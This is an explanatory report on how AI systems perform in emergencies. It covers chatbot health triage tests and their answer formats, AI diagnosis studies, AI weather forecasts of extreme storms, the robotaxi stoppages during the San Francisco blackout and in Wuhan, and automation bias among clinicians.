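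That ratio makes the effect sound more serious than it was. Of the 32 answers that changed after a remark, 30 stayed within the range the physicians had accepted. Some remarks were alarming rather than reassuring, and only 21 of the 40 changes, including those without a remark, were toward less urgent care. The remarks had no significant effect on vignettes with one right answer.

The test also showed that ChatGPT Health's banner linking to the 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline appeared erratically. Ten of the 14 vignettes about suicidal thoughts never produced it. For one patient, who had a specific method in mind, the banner appeared in all 16 responses when the prompt contained no laboratory results and in none of the 16 when it included normal ones. For another patient, who had no method in mind, it appeared in all 16 responses with results and seven of the 16 without. Normal blood tests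 do not make suicide less likely, so neither pattern makes clinical sense. With or without the banner, the written advice for the patient with a method in mind was always to see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, which the physicians had accepted.

### How much 64 responses can show

The 64 emergency responses came from four vignettes, each run 16 times with small changes. Repeating a question adds little information if the answer rarely changes. As one reviewer wrote, "the model isn't truly being stress tested 960 times".

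The published counts make it possible to estimate how much the repetition matters. ChatGPT Health under-triaged 15 of 16 responses for asthma with symptoms only, 13 of 16 for asthma with test results, five of 16 for ketoacidosis with test results and none of 16 for ketoacidosis with symptoms only. Statisticians correct for such clustering with a design effect:

Design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of responses per vignette, and ρ measures how alike the responses to one vignette are, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (identical). The four counts give a ρ of about 0.62, so the design effect is 1 + 15 × 0.62, or about 10.3. The 64 responses therefore carry roughly as much information as six independent cases (64 / 10.3).

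If the responses were independent, the 95% confidence interval for the under-triage rate of 51.6% would run from about 39% to 64%. Treating the six cases as the independent units widens it to about 12% to 91%, and even that is too narrow because the vignettes cover only two conditions. Ramaswamy and colleagues accept that the emergency sample is small but reply that the failures they found could harm patients. They are right that a few repeatable failures are enough to prove a fault, but estimating how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies would take dozens of different emergency cases.

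### The reply: how the answer format changes the result

Unlike ordinary use, the original test required the model to choose a letter from A to D, rely only on the information given and ask no clarifying questions. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) investigated how much of the result came from this format. ChatGPT Health was not available in their region, so they ran the basic version of all 60 vignettes through six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google.

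The team used the original prompt, then rewrote each vignette in words a patient might use, keeping all the medical facts. A physician checked the rewrites, and they replaced eight that had changed the content or the apparent urgency. The models answered the rewritten messages once in free text and once with a single letter. Two AI models assigned each free-text answer to one of the four levels.

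Accuracy across all 60 vignettes varied little with the format, from 78.7% to 84.4%, but the format made a large difference in the four emergencies. The table gives the number of under-triaged responses, with a range where the two AI raters disagreed.

| Emergency vignette | ChatGPT Health, original prompt | Six models, original prompt | Six models, free text | Six models, patient's wording and one letter |
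|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Asthma, symptoms only | 15 of 16 | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
| Asthma, with test results | 13 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 4–5 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, symptoms only | 0 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 6–9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Ketoacidosis, with test results | 5 of 16 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| All four | 52% | 17% | 50% | 21% |

The free-text rate of 50% almost matches the original headline figure, but most of those "misses" were advice to get care the same day. Given only asthma symptoms, the models told the patient to go to an urgent care clinic or emergency department within hours. Given only ketoacidosis symptoms, they told the patient to check glucose and ketones at once, see someone that day, and go to the emergency department if the readings were high or impossible to get. The scale has no level for same-day care, and the raters had instructions to score the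 main recommendation and ignore any conditions attached to it, so they put these answers in the 24-to-48-hour category.

About 60% of the free-text answers gave conditional advice of this kind, making emergency care depend on something the patient still had to check or report, and 37% asked the patient a question. In real use, the patient could reply and the advice could change, but neither team tested this.

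An earlier experiment by Fraile Navarro's team found that free text could also help. Given a different description of an asthma attack, Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 trials when it had to choose a letter and in all 25 when it wrote freely. Two Claude models always recommended emergency care in both formats. The team first concluded that natural conversation corrects triage errors, but withdrew that general claim after the larger replication. Whether free text helps or hurts depends on the model and the case.

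### What survives of each side

The 52% figure comes from one product's answers about two conditions in January 2026, so it is not the share of emergencies that chatbots in general miss. Other models given the same basic vignettes and the same prompt had a much lower rate.

But the format cannot explain all of ChatGPT Health's errors. On the asthma vignette with test results, the six other models chose the emergency department in all 12 runs with the original prompt, while ChatGPT Health chose it in only three of 16. On the symptoms-only asthma case, GPT-5.2 recommended emergency care in all 16 variants, so the prompt did not make the mistake unavoidable, although Claude Opus recommended it in only seven. ChatGPT Health ran on a version of GPT-5 mini, a smaller model than the leading ones in the replication, which may account for part of the gap.

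Fraile Navarro and colleagues argue that the fairest comparison is with ChatGPT Health's answers to the basic versions of the four vignettes, because those are the versions they ran on the other models. ChatGPT Health got one of the four wrong (25%), not far from the other models' 17%. But this comparison makes ChatGPT Health look better by chance, because it answered only one of the 16 variants of the symptoms-only asthma case correctly, and that one happened to be the basic version.

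The asthma case, which most of the six models under-triaged in every format, is harder to judge. Either the models share a weakness or the official answer is too strict. The physician who audited the replication did not think that a patient who can still speak in full sentences must go to an emergency department immediately. But the three physicians in the original study had agreed closely, and an inhaler that has failed four times is a good reason for caution. The stricter answer looks safer, though advice to get care within hours is far less dangerous than advice to wait up to two days.

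### OpenAI's response and later tests

Digital Health Insights reported that OpenAI welcomed the research but said people are meant to use ChatGPT Health in a conversation with follow-up questions. Those questions could well reveal a danger sign the patient hadn't mentioned. But real patients also leave out symptoms or describe them badly, so ChatGPT Health could perform better or worse in conversation than in the test.

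In June 2026 OpenAI announced that a newer model, GPT-5.5 Instant, was better at recognising when someone may need urgent care. According to OpenAI's *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), physicians compared the model's answers with answers that other physicians had written without AI, and found that the model's answers missed danger signs or failed to refer patients less often. This was the company's own evaluation. It covered health conversations in general and does not show how often the model under-triages emergencies.

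Independent tests of newer models suggest that missing half of all emergencies is not typical. *Evaluation of Large Language Models for Emergency Triage in Urology* (Cai, Bi and colleagues, 2026) tested six models in August 2026 on 50 vignettes, half of them emergencies. The prompts had no added instructions about format, and some vignettes included misleading reassurance. Four of the models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, sent every emergency to hospital in all three runs. The weakest, Claude Opus 4.8, sent emergencies to hospital in 93.3% of responses.

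Their scale was less strict, because it had only three levels and counted advice to go to the emergency department "as soon as possible" as correct. It had no level for care within 24 to 48 hours, the category ChatGPT Health's errors fell into. Some answers that chose the right level were still unsafe. The urologists found dangerous errors, meaning ones that could cause delay, harm or unsafe self-treatment, in 28 of the 900 responses.

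Some models avoid missing emergencies by treating many other cases as urgent. *Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau and colleagues, 2026) used 112 psychiatric vignettes and found almost the reverse of the ChatGPT Health pattern. The chatbots under-triaged the patient in 23 of 415 responses to emergencies (5.5%), each time by one level. They did worst on patients who needed an assessment within a week, rating 19.6% correctly. In 763 of their 786 errors, they recommended more urgent care than the patient needed.

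A low under-triage rate can therefore reflect a cautious threshold rather than an ability to tell cases apart, as with the alerts in Copenhagen. The remaining misses resembled the asthma errors. The chatbots often noted that a patient was deteriorating badly but chose a lower level because the patient was not actively suicidal or violent. They reported high confidence in all 23 answers, so a warning based on reported confidence would have caught none of them.

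Some newer models are still weak on breathing problems. In the respiratory test *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, ChatGPT-5.5 under-triaged in 4 of 50 responses to high-risk cases (8%), Gemini 3.5 Flash in 8 (16%) and Grok 4.1 in 11 (22%). Their rates across all 150 responses were lower, at 4.7%, 9.3% and 13.3% respectively. Some difference is inevitable because patients who need no care cannot be under-triaged.

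Chatbots also often give incomplete responses to people in crisis. *Large language models for late-life depression* reports that ChatGPT gave a complete crisis response in 12 of the 30 cases that called for one, Gemini in 8, and Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, in 4.

All these results come from written cases, and evidence from real use is scarce. Alamoudi, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Patient safety and health equity of AI-enabled triage tools in primary care*, searched for studies that followed actual patients and found four. Each tested an older, rule-based type of tool. Under-triage ranged from 2% to 17.2%, but the studies defined it differently, and none measured harm to patients directly.

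### Diagnosis and urgency in emergency departments

AI has done much better at diagnosing emergency patients. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, a system that coordinates several AI agents to question a simulated patient, order tests and debate the diagnosis. It correctly diagnosed 80% of typical emergency cases, compared with 47% for generalist physicians, according to Microsoft AI's *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, it scored 83%, compared with 36% for physicians who could look things up.

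According to 凤凰网's Chinese news report *微软推出AI医疗诊断系统* (2026), the emergency cases came from a database of American emergency visits, and the specialists who would normally treat the hardest cases did not take part. Real patients may also give less orderly answers than simulated ones, and the simulation "did not establish patient outcomes", as EconoTimes put it in *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026). A gap of 33 percentage points is still very large and is strong evidence that such a system could help a generalist who is unsure of a diagnosis.

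The hard journal cases also show that models can learn about diseases that few patients have. Doctors publish detailed accounts of unusual illnesses, and these accounts end up in training data. But a model probably lacks examples of the same illness at different stages, with a record of how quickly each patient got worse.

An earlier study in *Science*, from April 2026, used the records of 76 real patients at a Boston emergency department. It compared OpenAI's o1-preview model with two experienced physicians, all working only from the written records, according to Smithsonian Magazine's *AI outperformed doctors at diagnosing real world ER patients*. Epocrates reported that the model's diagnosis at the patients' first assessment was correct or nearly correct in 67.1% of cases, compared with 50.0% and 55.3% for the physicians. The model's lead was greatest at this stage, when the records contained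 the least information.

Rating urgency in real patients has proved harder. *Is Artificial Intelligence Ready for Emergency Department Triage?* (Nedos, Zagalioti and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models on the records of 39,375 patients at a hospital in Thessaloniki, Greece. It measured how well the models' urgency ratings agreed with those of the physicians on duty, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The best model, from DeepSeek, scored 0.467, and GPT-5 Instant scored only 0.176.

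The models were especially poor at identifying patients who needed the shock room, where the hospital treats those in immediate danger. The study measured this with the F1 score, which combines sensitivity and positive predictive value and is high only when both are. Claude Sonnet 4, the best model at choosing a department, scored 0.872 for eye patients but 0.185 for the shock room. It often sent shock room patients to internal medicine. A patient with chest pain or a fever might belong in any of several departments, depending on how ill they are, whereas an eye complaint points to one.

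These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. The physicians' ratings were the answer key, so a model that correctly disagreed with a physician lost marks. Even so, the results fit the ChatGPT Health test, in which the model sometimes identified ketoacidosis and still sent the patient home. High diagnostic accuracy is therefore not enough to show that a chatbot will tell people to go to hospital in time.

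### Weather models and unprecedented storms

Weather forecasting allows a cleaner test of how AI models perform beyond their training data, because researchers can remove the strongest storms from the record and retrain a model. A conventional forecasting model uses the laws of physics, which apply to a storm of any strength, to calculate how air, heat and moisture will move. An AI weather model learns from decades of past weather how one state of the atmosphere tends to lead to the next. It is much faster and often more accurate on average, but the patterns it learns may not hold for a storm stronger than any in its data.

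In a 2025 study in *PNAS*, Y. Qiang Sun, Pedram Hassanzadeh and colleagues trained several versions of an AI model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015. One version learned from all the data, while another learned from data without any tropical cyclones of Categories 3 to 5, the three strongest classes. They then tested both on Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023. The two versions forecast the world's weather about equally well in general, but the one trained without strong cyclones badly underestimated the Category 5 storms.

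Other versions were trained on data that left out strong cyclones from a single ocean basin, either the North Atlantic or the western Pacific. They could still forecast Category 5 storms in that basin to some extent, apparently because they had learned from strong storms elsewhere, so a storm that is unprecedented in one region can still resemble storms in the training data.

The rain that flooded Dubai in April 2024 was about twice the heaviest in the training data for that region, yet Google DeepMind's GraphCast model forecast it accurately eight days ahead. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues studied the forecast and concluded that the model had drawn on similar storms in other parts of the world. They found no evidence that it had extrapolated from weaker storms.

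The way developers train many of these models adds a further pull toward the middle. They often penalise the squared difference between forecast and outcome, and the forecast that minimises this penalty is the average of the possible outcomes. If a storm is equally likely to peak at 100 or 160 miles per hour, the best forecast by this measure is 130, which is 30 too low if the worst happens. In general, for an outcome Y and the information X available beforehand:

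Variance of the forecasts = variance of Y − average variance of Y that remains once X is known

Forecasts made this way therefore vary less than the weather does, and the gap grows as they look further ahead and more uncertainty remains.

Zhongwei Zhang, Erich Fischer and colleagues compared several AI weather models, including GraphCast, with the main physics-based model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. The physics-based model was more accurate for record heat, cold and wind at nearly every forecast length, although AI models had beaten it on standard tests. The AI models tended to forecast too few records and to underestimate how extreme they would be. The more the weather exceeded the old record, the larger their errors were.

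AI forecasts of actual hurricanes have nonetheless been very good. Google DeepMind's cyclone model had less than half the average five-day position error of the US government's main global model in the 2025 Atlantic season, according to preliminary figures from Brian McNoldy, a hurricane researcher at the University of Miami. When Hurricane Melissa was still a tropical storm, Philippe Papin, a forecaster at the US National Hurricane Center, noted that about 40 of the DeepMind model's 50 forecasts showed it reaching Category 5. Melissa struck Jamaica as a Category 5 hurricane in October.

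This success is compatible with the FourCastNet experiment. Google DeepMind had trained its model on the recorded tracks and strengths of nearly 5,000 past cyclones as well as on general weather data, so the model had examples of Category 5 storms to learn from. Producing 50 forecasts also reduces the tendency to predict average outcomes, since each forecast can show an extreme outcome even when the average of all 50 does not. A hurricane's path also depends largely on the winds around it, which can be ordinary even when the storm is exceptional.

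Extrapolation matters most when a forecast depends on the strength of an event and the training data contains nothing comparable. Heatwaves are a particular concern because a warming climate keeps producing record temperatures. Forecasters can reduce the risk by running a physics-based model alongside the AI model and giving the physics-based model more weight when conditions approach the limits of the training data. Physics-based models can be wrong too, but a shortage of past examples does not affect them in the same way.

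## Many failures at once: robotaxis, blackouts and overloaded human support

A physics-based forecast is a good backup for an AI forecast because the two tend to fail for different reasons. Many backups lack this advantage. For example, a driverless car and the remote staff who help it may depend on the same mobile network, and one power cut can create work for both at once. Emergencies often cause such common-cause failures.

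### How a shared cause defeats backups

Suppose a system has three backups and each fails 1% of the time. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail together is 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01, or one in a million. Now suppose that a tenth of each backup's failures come from a cause that disables all three, such as a flood in the room that houses them. Each still fails 1% of the time, but the chance that all three fail together is much higher:

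Chance that all three fail = (0.1 × 0.01) + (0.9 × 0.01)³ ≈ 0.001

The system now loses all its backups about once in a thousand uses instead of once in a million. A fourth backup in the same room would hardly help, because the flood would disable it too. Reducing shared failures from a tenth of all failures to a hundredth would make a total failure about ten times rarer.

Testing each backup separately would not reveal the problem, since the failure rate is 1% in both cases. The same is true of a fleet of cars. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that each of 800 cars has a 1% chance of stopping unexpectedly in any hour. If the stops are independent, about eight cars stop in a typical hour, and the operator can hire enough people to deal with them. If a tenth of the stops instead come from a cause that halts every car at once, the average is still eight an hour, but all 800 cars stop together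 about once every thousand hours, or six weeks.

### The San Francisco blackout of 20 December 2025

Waymo, Alphabet's driverless taxi company, had about 1,000 cars in San Francisco in December 2025, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025). On Saturday 20 December, a substation fire cut power to 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the electricity company's customers in the city. Traffic lights went dark across a wide area.

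Waymo's cars treat an unlit traffic light as a four-way stop. Sometimes the car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it is safe to cross, and waits for the reply. The worker advises the car but does not steer it, and the car's software can reject the advice. On an ordinary day the reply usually comes promptly.

Human support took longer to answer during the blackout. The timeline below combines Waymo's January account to the state regulator (Waymo, 2026) with the city's reply, *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026).

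| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the burning substation and find a Waymo car blocking traffic |
| About 3 pm | Waymo starts recalling cars because some of its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Confirmation requests rise well above the usual number, and response times lengthen |
| 5:14 pm | Dispatchers send out an ambulance, and a stopped Waymo car blocks its way |
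| 5:32 pm | Dispatchers send firefighters to a building fire, and a Waymo car blocks one of the later units |
| About 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives its largest number of reports about driverless cars |

Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymo cars spent time in the blackout area, and the company logged 1,593 stoppages there. A stoppage is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96% of them, the car eventually drove on by itself. A company spokesperson said Waymo's roadside staff or tow trucks had to retrieve 62 cars.

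Some reports mistook the number of stoppages for the number of cars. KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026) described more than 1,500 robotaxis as stuck, and SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, repeated the mistake. Waymo did not have that many cars in the city. The 829 cars stopped about twice each on average.

The number of stoppages is also an imperfect measure of the disruption. Waymo says that the count includes stops caused by ordinary congestion and other drivers, and that only a review of each case can show whether the car needed help. But a two-minute stop and a half-hour stop both count once. Even at two minutes each, the stops would add up to 53 hours. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo declined to disclose how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

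### How the backlog grew

A backlog grows whenever requests arrive faster than staff can answer them:

Growth in backlog per minute = requests per minute − (number of staff × requests each person handles per minute)

Nobody outside Waymo can apply this formula to the blackout, because the company has not published the numbers. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by Senator Edward J. Markey's office, states that all seven American companies the office asked refused to disclose how often their vehicles need remote help.

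A hypothetical example shows how quickly a queue can become unmanageable. Suppose ten people are available to help San Francisco's cars and each normally answers one request a minute.

| Illustrative case | Requests per minute | Answers per minute | Backlog after an hour | Wait for a new request |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Ordinary evening | 8 | 10 | Almost none | About 12 seconds |
| More requests | 12 | 10 | 120 | 12 minutes |
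| More requests, each taking 90 seconds | 12 | 6.7 | 320 | 48 minutes |

In this example, 50% more requests lengthen the average wait from 12 seconds to 12 minutes. If requests fell back to eight a minute after an hour, the staff would still need another hour to clear the 120 waiting cars. If junctions were also so jammed that each request took 50% longer to assess, the average wait would reach 48 minutes.

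A waiting car cannot send requests from other junctions, which limits the backlog, but stopped cars can also trap one another. Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, pointed to images of robotaxis blocking other robotaxis and suggested that sorting requests poorly could make delays spiral. For example, if staff answer requests strictly in order of arrival, they may clear a car that still can't move because a car ahead of it is waiting for an answer.

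Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote agents are on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or one agent for every 43 cars. KQED reported that Waymo employs 70, but the total workforce must be larger because agents work in shifts around the clock. The 70 include the team that deals with crashes and emergency services. Only that team can move a stopped car remotely, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

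The figure dates from February 2026, so the number on duty during the blackout may have been different. If 70 people had worked only on San Francisco's cars and spent a minute on each request, they would have taken about 12 minutes to answer one request from each of the 829 cars. Waymo's director of product management, Chinmay Jain, said at the hearing that the company could add remote help when demand rose. It evidently did not add enough on 20 December, and it would not say how many people it had since added for surges.

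The phone line that firefighters and dispatchers use when a Waymo car is in their way also slowed down. Between about 3 pm and 8 pm, the city's 911 dispatchers called it 31 times and spent two hours and 36 minutes on those calls, most of that on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. According to SFCTA, Waymo attributed the delays to the same surge in requests from its cars. The hotline was meant to help when a car stayed stuck, and it was overloaded at the same time as the staff who answered the cars' requests.

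The hotline had also failed on 8 June 2025, during another activation of the city's emergency operations centre. Dispatchers made five calls lasting 38 minutes in total without an effective response, and Waymo acted only after a text message from Mayor Daniel Lurie. He contacted the company directly again during the blackout. Going through the mayor is useful as a last resort, but it isn't practical for 31 calls. A California law that has since taken effect requires operators to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

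### Explanations for the backlog

Waymo regards the backlog mainly as the result of an outdated safety rule. Its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*, so most of them could evidently handle a dark junction. The company had introduced the confirmation checks out of caution when it had few cars, and they had worked in smaller outages. But the number of requests rises with both the size of the fleet and the share of signals that are dark. Other things being equal, ten times as many cars meeting dark signals ten times as often would send a hundred times as many requests.

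Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who studies the safety of self-driving vehicles, blamed Waymo's management rather than the cars' software. He told Fortune that Waymo's problems during the blackout looked like an "operational management failure", because the company could not help so many cars at once. He also said it should have suspended its service as soon as the cars began having trouble.

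The timeline supports Koopman on the delay. Waymo says its cars had no notable difficulty with dark signals before about 5 pm, but dispatchers had been calling the hotline since about 3 pm. Waymo had good reason to prepare after three hours of dark signals and a power failure at its own facilities, although a few calls would not prove that the whole fleet was in trouble. Suspending service early would also have left people without rides while train service was reduced.

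Management and software are hard to separate because the software determines how many requests the staff receive. Waymo's main remedies involve both. The company can now mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests. An internal alert also warns staff when requests about dark signals suddenly rise, which gives managers more time to add staff or stop sending out cars. Only another large outage or a realistic exercise would show whether these changes are sufficient.

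The outage disrupted cellular service, which may also have contributed. Several experts told Axios they suspected cars had lost contact with the remote centres. Smith raised the same possibility but called it speculation. In its filing, Waymo blames the volume of requests and does not mention a loss of signal.

A surge in requests is enough to explain the long waits, and Waymo said the backlog slowed the hotline, which supports that explanation. But patchy coverage could have made the waits longer on some streets. The cause matters for the next emergency because extra staff can shorten a queue but can't reach a car with no connection.

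### Harm to emergency services

The most serious delay on record involved the ambulance that left at 5:14 pm. City staff called Waymo at 5:28 pm to have the stopped car moved, and at 5:55 pm they were still asking when a crew would come. The ambulance arrived 40 minutes late. The city has not said what happened to the patient.

The fire department recorded two other cases. At the substation, firefighters had to move the Waymo car themselves to make room for more fire engines. At the building fire, the first crew arrived in four minutes, but a Waymo car blocked an additional unit. Dispatchers had already messaged driverless car companies to avoid the area. One dispatcher who had called Waymo about the car was still on hold 21 minutes after the first message.

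The city identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, stopped Waymo cars blocked public transport vehicles, delaying one by 41 minutes. First responders recorded at least four incidents in which they moved cars, but Waymo knew of only two. City staff believe many incidents went unrecorded because they were too busy to report them.

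The city warns that the effects of the cars are hard to separate from those of the outage. Its dispatchers received 3,978 emergency calls that day, about 40% more than average, and the large majority did not concern driverless cars. Calls to the fire department rose by 58%, partly because people were stuck in lifts. Jammed junctions would have slowed some ambulances even without any Waymo cars on the road.

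The 40-minute delay is easier to attribute because the dispatch records identify a particular car in the ambulance's way. Nobody has similar evidence for the city as a whole. Reports rose sevenfold from the previous Saturday, but that increase does not show how many minutes the cars added to emergency response times. Data on where each car stopped and for how long would allow a much better estimate, but Waymo has asked the regulator to treat those details as confidential.

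### The Wuhan stoppage of 31 March 2026

Just over three months later, robotaxis in the central Chinese city of Wuhan stopped together, this time without a blackout. Police began receiving reports at 8:57 pm that cars from Apollo Go, the robotaxi service of the Chinese technology company Baidu, were blocking roads, according to Caixin Global's *Baidu's Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). A traffic officer said that at least 100 cars had stopped. The police blamed a suspected system failure and reported no injuries, though online videos showed that other vehicles had hit some of the stopped cars.

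One passenger, Lu Guanggu, was on an elevated ring road when his car stopped. His 20-minute journey took nearly two hours (Wang, 2026, *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*). He could open the doors, but he stayed inside because traffic was passing close by. Customer service did not answer his repeated calls. About half an hour after the car stopped, an automated message gave the cause as a "network issue".

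Another passenger, however, reached a member of staff within seconds of pressing the SOS button, was told there was a network fault and got out, according to FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026). If that call used the car's own mobile connection, the fault was probably in Baidu's systems rather than the city's phone network.

Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, also thought a breakdown in communication between the cars and Baidu's central systems was more likely than a fault in the driving software. A commentary in 凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026) presents this explanation as established but gives no official source. The simultaneous stops suggest a shared cause, which could be a lost connection, a faulty update or a central server failure, but there is not enough public evidence to tell which.

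No official finding has settled the cause of the failure either. City transport officials promised in April to publish the results of their investigation. China stopped issuing new robotaxi permits that month and completed a safety review of the whole industry in late June. By late July, when some cities had begun issuing permits again, neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed the details of the cause, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze* (2026). Apollo Go began carrying passengers again in some of Wuhan's outer districts in August, but Baidu still had not explained the failure in early September.

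Without a published cause, it is difficult for other companies and cities to learn from the incident. If the central servers failed, cars need to be able to finish a trip or park without them, but if an update was faulty, operators need to test updates on a few cars first. A city also cannot check whether Baidu has fixed the right problem.

The two stoppages had different causes. In San Francisco, an outside event created more work than Waymo's staff could handle, and most of the stopped cars eventually drove on. In Wuhan, the streets were normal, and the failure probably began inside the system meant to support the cars. In both cases, the cars failed at the same time as the help that passengers or firefighters needed.

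### Why stopping is safe for one car and dangerous for a fleet

When a driverless car's software cannot tell whether it is safe to continue, stopping is usually the better choice. A crash can kill someone, while a stopped car normally causes a short delay and some risk of being hit from behind. Engineers use the term "minimal risk condition" for the state a car should reach in these situations. Reaching it is a form of fallback, meaning what a system does, or who takes over, when it cannot carry on.

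This reasoning applies only to a single stopped car that traffic can flow around. When many cars stop at once, the harm grows faster than the number of cars, because each blocked junction also removes a way around the others. Suppose an ambulance must pass through 20 junctions, each with the same independent chance of being blocked. If that chance is 1 in 1,000, the ambulance has a 98% chance of a clear route. If it is 1 in 20, the ambulance's chance falls to 36%. These numbers are invented, and drivers can often find a detour, but a detour is also less likely to be clear when many junctions are blocked.

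A single car can do serious harm if it stops in the wrong place. On 1 March 2026, a Waymo car blocked an ambulance on its way to a mass shooting in Austin, Texas. A fleet makes such blockages more likely, especially in a disaster, when more emergency vehicles are on the road and more traffic lights are out.

San Francisco's trains also depend on electricity and had to reduce their service during the same blackout. The Next Web (2026) therefore overstated the difference when it described correlated failure of this kind as a risk without an equivalent in conventional transport. Stopped robotaxis do, however, block streets that ambulances need, while trains mostly block their own tracks.

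Where the cars stop therefore matters more than whether they stop. Zhu argued that the Wuhan cars should have pulled over instead of stopping in traffic lanes. Lu's car left the main carriageway only after the SOS system responded, so it could apparently move to a safer place but did not do so without help.

Several American companies told Senator Markey's office that their vehicles are designed to reach a minimal risk condition, typically by pulling off the road, when they can't contact remote staff in time. The office pointed out that this assumes the car can pull off the road without remote help. Smith would set a minimum standard for what counts as a minimal risk condition. On the industry's scale of automation, a Level 4 vehicle has to reach a safe state without human help. If a car simply pauses in a busy lane where a human driver would not, Smith says, it arguably belongs in Level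 3, in which a person must be ready to take over.

A better fallback would have a car at a dark signal cross slowly when the way is clear, park if it cannot confirm that, and stop in the lane only when it can do neither. Operators could also limit how many cars stop on the same route, since a choice that is safe for one car can block a street when 50 cars make it at once.

Making the cars less hesitant could cause crashes, because some of the delays on 20 December may have prevented them. But human confirmation does not guarantee safety. American investigators found that a Waymo car had illegally passed a school bus displaying its stop sign after a remote worker gave the car incorrect information. An operator can reasonably drop most of the checks if it knows that its cars cross dark junctions safely without help. Otherwise, it should keep them off the road during a blackout.

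An earthquake would be a harder test than either stoppage. Within a minute, it could knock out traffic signals, damage the mobile network and block roads, while calls from injured people filled the emergency lines. Remote staff would be least able to help when the cars needed them most. Koopman and San Francisco's officials worry about this scenario, and the city has asked for emergency plans that become more demanding as fleets grow.

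### The ordinary crash record

On ordinary days, robotaxis appear to be much safer than human drivers. Waymo said at the March hearing that its cars in San Francisco had 88% fewer crashes involving serious injury or death than human drivers. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said in November 2026 that Apollo Go's safety record was about ten times that of human drivers, according to Gasgoo's *Robin Li states at APEC that Apollo Go's safety record is approximately* (2026). Both figures come from companies that sell the rides, and such comparisons depend on which roads and human drivers they include.

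Even if the true reduction is smaller, it could prevent many injuries, because Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. Serious crashes happen in ordinary traffic every day, while blackouts on the scale of San Francisco's are rare, so the benefit over a year could easily exceed the known harm from 20 December.

However, crash statistics don't count the harm to patients when a stopped robotaxi blocks their ambulance. They also come mostly from days when traffic signals work and remote staff answer promptly, so they are poor evidence of how a fleet will behave when signals fail and staff are slow to respond. A city can accept that robotaxis reduce crashes and still limit how many may operate during a blackout.

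## Following automated advice under pressure

Unlike a robotaxi, most emergency tools leave the final decision to a person, who is supposed to catch the tool's mistakes. Automation bias weakens that protection. It can lead the person to act on a wrong suggestion (an error of commission) or to miss a problem because the tool did not flag it (an error of omission).

Omissions are harder to notice than bad advice because they leave no advice to check afterwards. The Epic Sepsis Model is an alert system that hundreds of American hospitals used to detect sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis (Sánchez, 2026), reports that the system missed two-thirds of sepsis cases when researchers checked it against 38,455 hospital stays. Staff who waited for an alert would have responded late to most of their sepsis patients, though the researchers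 did not measure how many staff waited.

Someone who makes a wrong decision with a tool might have made the same mistake alone, so researchers studying automation bias often ask for an unaided answer first and count how many correct answers people abandon after wrong advice. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, had 28 pathology experts estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeat the task two weeks later with an AI estimate. The AI improved their performance overall, but they abandoned correct first answers after wrong advice at a rate of about 7%. Earlier medical studies found rates of 6% to 11%.

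### Why people defer to a tool

Accepting a suggestion saves effort, especially when checking it takes as much work as solving the problem alone. A radiologist can check a marked spot on an image by looking at it, but a doctor checking a suggested diagnosis has to reason through the whole case. Sánchez suggests that this difference may explain why AI has helped doctors more reliably with images than with open-ended diagnosis, though no trial has tested the idea.

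People also assume that the tool knows something they don't. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), 46 physicians answered medical questions before and after seeing a language model's answer. When the physicians had been right and the model was wrong, they kept their own answer 92% of the time if the model's answer had no supporting citation, but only 35% of the time if it had one. The study did not assign citations at random, so the answers with and without them may have differed in other ways. People defer to human experts too. In an experiment that Sánchez describes, the same wrong advice harmed physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

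Divided attention leaves less time to compare a tool's output with the evidence. A dispatcher may be listening to a caller, typing and sending an ambulance at once. Human factors research has mostly linked automation bias to such multitasking, but Rosbach and colleagues note that the bias also occurs when people have only one task, so a heavy workload cannot be the whole cause.

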